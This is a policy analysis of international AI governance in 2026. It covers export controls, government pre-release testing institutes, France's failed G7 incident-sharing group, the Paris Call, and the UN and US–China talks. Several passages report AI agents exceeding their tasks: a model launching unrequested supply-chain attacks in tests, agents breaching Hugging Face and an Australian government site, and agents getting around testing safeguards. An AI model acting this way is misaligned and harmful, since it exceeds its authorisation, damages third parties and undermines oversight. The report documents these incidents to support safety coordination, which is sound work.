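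Former Trump advisers also had this worry, but about trade. In July 2025 the president had created a programme to sell packages of American chips, models and tools abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said officials could not still care about the strategy behind the programme if they were willing to cut off foreign access to the best models so abruptly. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, also warned that restrictions could undercut the president's strategy.

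The Snowden case also shows the limits of Kerry's argument. Europeans talked about replacing American services after 2013, yet American companies still dominate cloud computing. Distrust led more to lawsuits and new rules than to a mass departure. Similarly, in June and July 2026 the EU kept asking for Mythos and joined Pax Silica while promoting European alternatives.

Washington has leverage, but it did not use it in June to build rules with its allies. The commitments came from Anthropic, which promised the US government earlier access to its models, prompt warnings about serious misuse and computing power for joint research. The company hopes this cooperation can become a template for global coordination, but no ally is a party to it. Lutnick also did not tell other governments what they would have to do to keep their access.

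Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government. Allies could also see in advance which models they might lose access to and prepare substitutes, though they would still have no say in where Washington set the thresholds.

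## Testing models and sharing incident reports across borders

Several governments run institutes that test the most capable AI models, often before release, with the developers' consent. In autumn 2026, France proposed a high-level G7 group that would assess such models and share incident reports, but the United States would not commit to it. The US government also asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then reportedly dropped the request. British testing has therefore continued, but it still depends on developers' cooperation and on the US government not blocking it.

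### How pre-release testing works

Before officials can test a model, its developer has to agree to give them access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

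The institute's staff then measure what a model can do, look for safety risks and send the developer suggestions for reducing them. The developer decides what to change and whether to release the model. The Americans planned to work with the British institute on this feedback, because the two governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

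Officials can learn about a dangerous ability early enough to warn the people who protect hospitals or power grids. Developers get advice from government specialists, who may have information about weapons or foreign hackers that no company is allowed to see.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victims rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to a September report by The Next Web, a technology news site.

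These figures suggest that the newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions, but they do not show how often it would do so with the classifiers on. Early access gave OpenAI a chance to act on the findings before release, but AISI did not report them publicly until 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

### The institutes and their network

Britain created AISI in 2023, the year it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

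Its American counterpart is much smaller, although most of the leading developers are American. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government has renamed it twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

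CAISSI has also had an unstable year. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closer contact with Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Publishing the research again would help show whether those fears are justified, because outsiders could compare it with AISI's.

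France has a national institute for evaluating AI, called INESIA, and Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have their own institutes. They meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including the EU and Kenya, and took its present name a year later. Its members compare methods so that test results from one country can be interpreted in another, but the network has no power over developers.

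Singapore led one of the joint exercises, in which nine members tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both judged the answers. The participants found that the safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that the AI judge's reliability also varied by language.

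A government therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse it in Telugu. The exercise was easier to organise than a test of an unreleased American model, because the members didn't need permission to download open-weight models. It improved their methods but didn't show whether they could get access to the models that worry governments most.

### France's proposal for a high-level group

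Incident sharing became urgent in 2026 because AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during an internal cybersecurity test, and METR later estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. In late September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation, Business Standard reported. A victim may see only the intrusion, while the developer has the records that explain it. If they are in different countries, their governments need a quick way to combine this information and warn other possible targets.

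At Evian, French president Emmanuel Macron told reporters that the relevant agencies should cooperate first, to give governments "a smooth government-to-government relationship" on security, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). His digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, then held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the other members to commit to a high-level working group. The group would assess the safety of the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents.

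At the online meeting on 20 October, only the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security. Five invited countries joined for the separate item on protecting minors. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with the others on risk assessment and information sharing. France then issued its chair's statement.

According to Akinai, the chair's statement covers dangers from the models themselves, such as cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could cause people to lose control of a system, and dangers from misuse, including cyberattacks and others ministers had recognised in May. Ministers discussed what developers could do about these dangers at every stage, including before putting a model on the market, but did not agree on any mandatory measures.

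In the statement, France said that G7 members needed a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. It proposed to use work already under way, including the national institutes, their network, the Hiroshima reporting framework and several bodies that write technical standards. Developers and independent experts would contribute voluntarily. France listed the high-level group only as one option for improving coordination between four existing G7 channels:

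| Channel | Who belongs to it, or which G7 track it is in |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital track |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign affairs track |

A single incident could involve all four channels. If an AI agent broke into a payment system that banks in several countries use, cybersecurity agencies would look for the flaw while financial authorities tried to keep payments moving. Digital officials would talk to the developer, and diplomats might have to reassure a government that suspected a deliberate attack by another state. Officials in each channel could do their own work well and still lack information that officials in another channel already had.

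The chair's statement and Le Hénanff's account describe the group differently. In the statement, it would coordinate the four channels, especially when a serious problem developed quickly. A few senior officials able to phone each other could do much of that. Le Hénanff also wanted the group to assess models, which would take skilled testers, secure computers and the developers' cooperation. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* even says the group would test models itself.

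### Why the United States refused

The United States made its position clear before the October meeting. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, it urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI. A White House official said Washington would press them to oppose new AI oversight bodies, according to Rozen and Whittington in *Les États-Unis prônent une approche non interventionniste en matière de réglementation*. Michael Kratsios, who had insisted in 2020 that the Global Partnership on AI would not make policy, co-hosted the meeting and argued that governments should write new rules only for truly new situations.

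Le Hénanff told the French Senate on 4 November that her effort had failed. The United States was not ready to issue a joint statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. That assessment may be a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science advisers. Le Hénanff regretted the decision and said France would continue the work with other Europeans, using INESIA and the public research institute Inria.

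An anonymous White House official gave Politico different reasons, saying that the body France proposed lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe use of models.

The complaint about responsibilities has some basis, given the two descriptions of the group. But the Americans could have asked for a narrower group that, for example, kept a list of emergency contacts and agreed on a form for reporting incidents. That would have needed few staff, and the four channels already exist. For the other members, the Super Intelligence Force is a poor substitute because it works with American agencies and companies. It gives a French or Japanese official no agreed way to find out about an incident at an American laboratory.

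Washington's request to wait is easier to defend. If American officials were still working out how dangerous the models were, they had reason not to sign a common assessment yet. But a group for sharing incidents does not need a finished assessment. Governments share warnings about software flaws while they are still investigating them, when the information is most useful.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December, but they appear not to have taken place by 3 December. On 1 December she told other EU ministers in Brussels that Europe should help shape the rules on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. After 31 December, the government that refused the group will set the G7's agenda.

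Canadian prime minister Mark Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have promoted a different body, a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. In *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, Karadeglija (2026) reports that Solomon said on 3 December that a global board for AI safety had become more urgent. He spoke days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. Asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

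Solomon also announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study AI-enabled attacks and how to detect and stop them. That funding does not depend on whether anyone sets up the board. The board would face the same objection the White House made to the French group, because it would also be a new international body, and probably a larger one.

### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It had let American bodies test the model beforehand but not AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation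 outside the United States had the model.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint says Anthropic "appears to have followed" the request by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations, so it may also have had its own reasons.

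The American official described the practice as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. This could still be consistent with the policy, because the US government had also reviewed Astra and may have finished in time for AISI to start. Mythos 5.1 came out two days before Astra, and AISI did not get it before release.

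Washington had only asked for British testing to be delayed, but a delay can have the same effect as a ban because a developer has limited time between finishing a model and releasing it. If American officials use all of that time, AISI can examine the model only after the public or selected customers have it. AISI can still warn people about problems, but it loses its best chance to persuade the developer to fix them before release.

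The request embarrassed Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He had gone to New York that week to promote Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, with AISI in a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the damage and said they were working closely with the Americans. The Americans were perhaps more likely to change their minds if Britain avoided a public quarrel.

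The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request and American developers could again give AISI early access. The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. If the report is right, AISI has Washington's permission to receive models but must still persuade each company to share them.

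### American demands for incident reports

Two days before that report, the new American task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interprets the two decisions as signs that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements may be weakening. That is plausible, because the reporting requirement went further than the voluntary testing he had preferred in the spring. But less than four weeks later, his officials rejected France's proposal as bureaucracy. Trump seems more willing to accept requirements that his own government imposes than ones it would share with allies.

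The usefulness of the reports will depend on what counts as an incident. A break-in at another company obviously should count. It is less clear whether a developer must report an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment, though reports of such near misses could help other laboratories find the same weakness before an agent succeeds. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, since a report may alarm customers, attract lawsuits or expose an unrepaired flaw to attackers.

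The United States is in the best position to collect these reports because the companies are there. Other governments may learn of an incident only if it affects someone in their own country and that person notices. They would benefit greatly if Washington passed on the reports, but the demand, as Reuters describes it, would require developers to report without promising to share anything with allies. The French group could have given G7 members a way to share the reports. Australia, whose website an OpenAI model entered, is not in the G7 and would have needed a separate arrangement.

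### Why British testing outlasted the G7 proposal

AISI needed a developer willing to share a model and an American government willing to tolerate that, but it did not need seven governments to agree on a text. Britain could repair the damage within weeks by lobbying directly, while France had to win a public commitment from an administration that was campaigning against new AI bodies.

AISI could also offer the Americans thorough model testing, since it has the staff and money for it and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for years. CAISI has far less money and no permanent leader, so American officials have good reason to want a second opinion from a close ally. Nobody in Washington has publicly given this as the reason for the reversal, but it would help explain why lobbying worked. France has testers at INESIA, but it asked the Americans to join a new group before showing them what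 they would gain from joining.

American control probably mattered as much as AISI's expertise. Washington can ask developers to withhold models again at any time, and it gave up nothing permanent by relenting in October. A standing G7 group would have given the other members a regular opportunity to ask about American companies' models and incidents. The finance ministers' planned exercises on AI-driven attacks also avoid this difficulty, because nobody will need to inspect a developer's models.

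This kind of cooperation is fragile and benefits some countries more than others. Britain may see a new American model before release, while France, Germany and Italy wait for whatever the British or American government chooses to tell them. At the start of December, Burnham said that he had asked AISI to work with industry on new international standards and had offered its expertise to other countries, according to elbalad.news' *كندا*. Carney welcomed the initiative. AISI can teach other governments its methods without anyone's permission, but developers may object if it also shares what it learned from their unreleased models.

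## Agreements beyond the G7: AI summits, the Paris Call, the United Nations and US–China talks

Governments have also sought agreement on frontier AI at international summits, at the United Nations, in the G20 and in direct talks between the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which revived much of what France had failed to get from the G7. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. Both have signed broader summit declarations, but those contain few verifiable obligations.

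### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI "poses significant risks", both from deliberate misuse and from systems that escape human control, and committed to risk-based policies, according to Transformer's *Leaked*. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release.

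Governments at the summit also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the International AI Safety Report, an ongoing review of the evidence on what advanced AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The report does not recommend particular policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it.

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The signatories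 included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

The companies had promised to publish a document by a fixed date, so outsiders could count how many did. The testing group METR found twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still twelve that December. Mistral AI, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu AI were not on its list. The leading American developers had kept their promise, but nobody made the others publish after the deadline. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a published framework could still be lax.

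Governments did less to keep their own promise from Seoul, which was to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025 did not mention thresholds, Transformer reported. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told the site that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Her view helps explain the omission, since she had little reason to spend the summit negotiating limits on a danger she doubted.

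People from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). China, France and India signed the statement, but press reports differ on the total number of signatories. Antena 3's *SUA și Marea Britanie au refuzat să semneze Acordul de la Paris*, which draws on AFP, gives 61 countries, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives 58. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, and warned against a few companies dominating the market. The summit also created an observatory, run by the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses.

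The United States refused to sign the third summit's main text, and so did Britain, which had started the series. In his speech, US vice president JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government cited the "national interest". Bradley had predicted that the new American administration would not want to sign a text like the draft, and had suggested that Britain should then consider refusing too.

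India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States and China both joined the declaration. Dozens of countries called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but critics found the text too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit the day before that his government rejected global governance of AI, but he could accept the declaration because it did not create any.

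The companies' separate promises in New Delhi, on usage statistics and under-represented languages, have had a more visible result, since the OECD now asks about both in the Hiroshima questionnaire. The summits may remain useful as a source of ideas that a permanent body turns into questions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants to host a summit as well, and French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed the idea when they met in April, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

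### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron brought together about fifty participants on 9 November 2026, some of them by video. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who signed that day:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
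| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Ten companies signed. Some accounts mention seven, which is the number of companies whose executives took part in the meeting, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary attended, but their countries did not sign. Germany and Italy did not sign either, so France and Canada were the only G7 signatories. The same two countries had proposed the Global Partnership on AI eight years earlier. All six of the smaller national companies that France had seated at the Evian lunch signed, although the German, Italian, Japanese and British governments did not.

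Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had already supported a similar text. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined when they published it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) points to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Macron's text cites the appeal approvingly, but most of the 20 countries did not sign the Paris Call on its first day.

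BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did xAI, Amazon, the Chinese government or any Chinese developer. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July in the year's best-known AI incident.

### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call is a voluntary declaration with three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and the exchange of information.

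The signatories first promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluators would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of human control. Governments, developers and researchers would use existing work, especially that of the international network of government testing institutes. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format and collect them in a public directory.

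That directory could correct the main fault of the Hiroshima reports, in which companies describe their tests but rarely give the results. Buyers could compare two models' results on the same test if both developers had used it. But the signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, without defining the term. A company could call almost any embarrassing result sensitive, sometimes with good reason, because a detailed account of how a model helped build a weapon might help someone build one. The text also lists only what the directory "could" contain, such as stress-test results and testers' methods for attacking a model.

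Under the second commitment, developers are to tell the public about their advanced models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also strengthen internal oversight, set up ways to interrupt a model's operation and let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. Because developers are to disclose only known risks, one that tests very little will have few to report. The independent evaluation is meant to make up for that, but the signatories did not specify how early the experts get access or how long they have.

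A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually interrupt it quickly. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone on the day it received the American order. The promise is much harder to keep for open-weight models, which Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish and Hugging Face distributes. Their developers can withdraw the download link but cannot stop copies that other people already have. The text also does not specify under what conditions a company would have to interrupt a model, or who would decide.

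The signatories also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is the strongest language in the declaration, but its force depends on the country. A French developer must comply with binding EU rules. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competent authorities are American, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary testing. The clause therefore adds little to what American companies must do until the US government adopts its own standards.

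Policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. At present, a hospital attacked by an AI agent from another country may not know whom to sue or in which court. Settling this would require legislation or treaties, not just a declaration.

Under the third commitment, the signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cybersecurity failures and possible losses of control, and will study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan secure, confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of reprisals. These channels may be the most practical item in the text, because a government can open one without waiting for the others. They matter most before a model's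 release, when a company's own staff may be the only people who know of a danger.

The official English texts of the Paris Call differ by one word. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories ask for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out "verification". This may be a drafting slip. Neither version creates a body to check whether anyone keeps the promises.

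### What the missing timetable and penalties mean

Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. Soft law normally has no penalties, and the threat of one might have kept the American companies away. The missing timetable is a bigger problem, because nobody can say when a signatory of the Paris Call is late in opening a whistleblower channel or contributing to the directory. A company can therefore remain in good standing for years without doing anything new. In Seoul, the companies had named a deadline, which let METR show who had met it.

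Mistral AI's record shows why deadlines and public registers matter. METR's count of safety frameworks ten months after the Seoul deadline included none from Mistral AI, and the company had not filed the Hiroshima report it pledged in May 2026. Outsiders know about both because they had a deadline or a public register to check. The Paris Call has neither, though its signatories could add them later.

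### Why France went outside the G7

France's digital minister had told senators on 4 November, five days before Macron's meeting, that the United States would not support a high-level G7 group on frontier AI. Five days is hardly enough time to gather fifty participants and negotiate a text, so France was probably preparing the Paris Call while it still hoped for a G7 agreement. Macron's office described the meeting as a continuation of the talks between leaders and executives at Evian.

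With the change of venue, France no longer needed every G7 government's consent, because anyone can sign an open declaration and a government that stays out cannot block it. France could also let companies sign as equals, which the G7 does not do. It kept the two tasks it had wanted for the high-level group, assessing advanced models and exchanging information about incidents, and got promises on both from OpenAI and Anthropic. The French presidency had less than two months left by then.

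Macron had used this method in November 2018, when he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which states, companies and civil society groups could all join. The United States did not join until 2021, under a different president. The new declaration is also open to later signatories, so France may be hoping that the United States will eventually join it too.

France gave up the American government's agreement, and American companies cannot provide it. In September, US officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If they made the same request about the independent experts in the Paris Call, the companies would have to choose between a voluntary promise to France and the wishes of a government that can restrict their exports. They would almost certainly follow their own government.

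The Japanese and British positions suggest that a government could agree with the aims and still not sign. Libnanews reported that after the meeting Takaichi supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risks and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain offered the help of its AI Security Institute. Both countries rely on good relations with Washington for early access to American models, which may have made them cautious about a text the United States had not signed, though neither has given this as a reason.

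### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. They are to publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where all UN members can take part and companies and researchers can contribute. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

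The main argument for working through the UN is that it gives more countries a say. A UN advisory body compared seven international initiatives on AI governance in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. Only the seven G7 members belonged to all of them. People outside the G7 use the same models, and an attacker with an AI agent can reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Lyon.

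In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The American representative argued that governing AI was not the UN's business. American opposition did not stop the panel, which depends more on published research and its members' time than on American consent. But it makes the American government less likely to act on the findings or encourage companies to give the panel non-public information.

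The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. Altman and Amodei addressed it on 23 September, and the signatories of the Paris Call cite that meeting as part of the groundwork for their own. However, the United States and China, as two of the council's five permanent members, can each veto a resolution, so the council could impose rules on frontier AI only if the two countries had already agreed on them.

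### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping of China, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Americans presented the name as agreed, but China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Reuters reported that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of the other term. This small disagreement shows that the two governments had not agreed on a joint text even for the announcement.

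The next exchange was due by November, when Trump and Xi expected to meet again. It is unclear whether officials held the exchange on time or what they achieved.

If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack by the US government. Through an incident channel, American officials could quickly explain that an experiment had gone wrong, and both sides could work to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 for similar reasons, although they trusted each other very little. An incident channel would work only if officials were willing to admit an accident early, but doing so may expose a company's secrets or a weakness in its security.

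American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI but did not issue a joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow promise about a danger both governments recognised, and it did not require either to reveal anything about its models. Limits on training or releasing models would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need to know what was happening in the other's data centres.

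### The G20 in Miami and under Britain

The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies outside the G7. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, its members adopted non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD's, which gave Western governments and China a common text. The principles are so general that governments with very different laws can all claim to follow them.

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to argue against new AI oversight bodies. The leaders had made no decision on frontier AI by the start of December, when they were due to meet in Miami. Trump had said a year earlier that he would not invite South Africa, which shows that a hostile host can exclude members even from a broad forum.

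The science academies of the G20 countries prepared a statement for the summit on how technology can help with floods, earthquakes and other disasters. They want stronger early-warning systems, common data standards and human oversight of AI tools, according to IT-Online's *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience* (2026). They left decisions on safety, security and access to national authorities. The proposals could save lives without addressing the dispute over who controls frontier models, which makes them easier for an American presidency to accept.

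Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, the same year the United States takes over the G7. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the British presidency, Libnanews reported. He wants to advance international standards and promote uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia. The second aim would help him win over countries that care more about getting AI than about restraining it.

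When Britain last chaired the G20, in 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board, the model for the AI board that Canada has proposed. A banking crisis had already hurt almost every member, and most of them had national supervisors who could carry out the board's recommendations. Few countries have an equivalent supervisor for AI. Britain will also need the consent of the United States and China for anything the G20 adopts, so an exchange of testing methods is a more realistic goal for 2027 than a new board.

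### Small groups and wide forums

The agreements differ most in whether they include the two governments whose companies lead the field:

| Agreement | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | A shared description of the risks |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Broad aims such as openness and inclusion |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | A call for secure and trustworthy AI |
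| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour | Annual reviews of the evidence |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | An incident channel and further talks |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Evaluation, incident alerts and ways to interrupt models |

The Paris Call supports the case for small groups, since its signatories agreed on more than the whole G7 could. A small group of willing participants can set specific tasks, test them and admit others once the tasks prove workable. But the states in this group do not control most frontier models. The Call's value comes largely from the participation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories have promised nothing under it.

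Wide forums have the opposite weakness of requiring little from their signatories. China and the United States could both sign the New Delhi declaration because it required almost nothing of them. Bletchley is a partial exception, since its signatories named serious dangers, including loss of control of AI. That made it easier for governments to justify funding testing institutes, though China did not join the smaller group that discussed pre-release testing with AI companies.

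Participation by the global South is useful even where it does not produce rules, and it does not require the United States to accept a global regulator. Governments that take part in the UN panel's work, or read results in a public directory, can choose better models for their schools and hospitals. They may also notice failures that American and European testers miss, for instance in languages the testers do not speak.

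A rule requiring every frontier model to pass certain tests before release would have to cover both American and Chinese developers. Otherwise, those that complied would bear a burden that their competitors avoided. No forum in 2026 came close to establishing such a rule. Of the existing arrangements, the US–China dialogue has the right members to negotiate one, but the other countries that would be affected are not represented there.

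## Protecting minors online: the G7 principles and national age limits

In 2026, G7 members agreed on more about children's safety online than about frontier AI, but left each government to set its own minimum age for social media. Australia, which is not in the G7, has required platforms to bar under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. Three months later, fewer children had accounts, but most still used social media. France's Constitutional Council has struck down a similar law, Britain is still writing its rules, and the EU has only a proposal. Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, and nobody yet knows whether a ban reduces it.

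### The seven principles of 29 May

The G7 digital ministers adopted seven principles at their Paris meeting. They apply to "digital services" in general (G7, 2026), so they cover AI chatbots as well as social media.

| Principle | What the ministers wanted | Words that strengthen or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Age assurance | Services find out which users are minors and keep them away from pornography, alcohol and tobacco | "consistent with applicable laws"; "technically feasible" |
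| 2. Safety by design | Protective default settings, and feeds that do not exploit children's attention | "should" |
| 3. Sexual abuse material | No child sexual abuse material or criminal sharing of intimate images, including AI-generated ones | "must be prevented", but "consistent with G7 members' current applicable legal obligations" |
| 4. Parental controls | Simple tools that work across different services | "interoperable when technically feasible" |
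| 5. Education | Children learn how digital services and AI work | Companies "should promote" tools and settings |
| 6. Risk management | Services look for risks to minors and reduce them | "should maintain responsive efforts" |
| 7. Cooperation | Companies work with researchers, parents and governments | Sharing data "can improve understanding" |

The ministers used "must" only in the third principle, where the word "current" means that no member has to change its law. The second principle, that recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online", would change platforms the most. But a company that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, so it has little reason to comply with a "should".

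The first principle does not set the age a service should check for, so a country with a limit of 16 and a country with no limit can both claim to follow it. The ministers also noted that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches".

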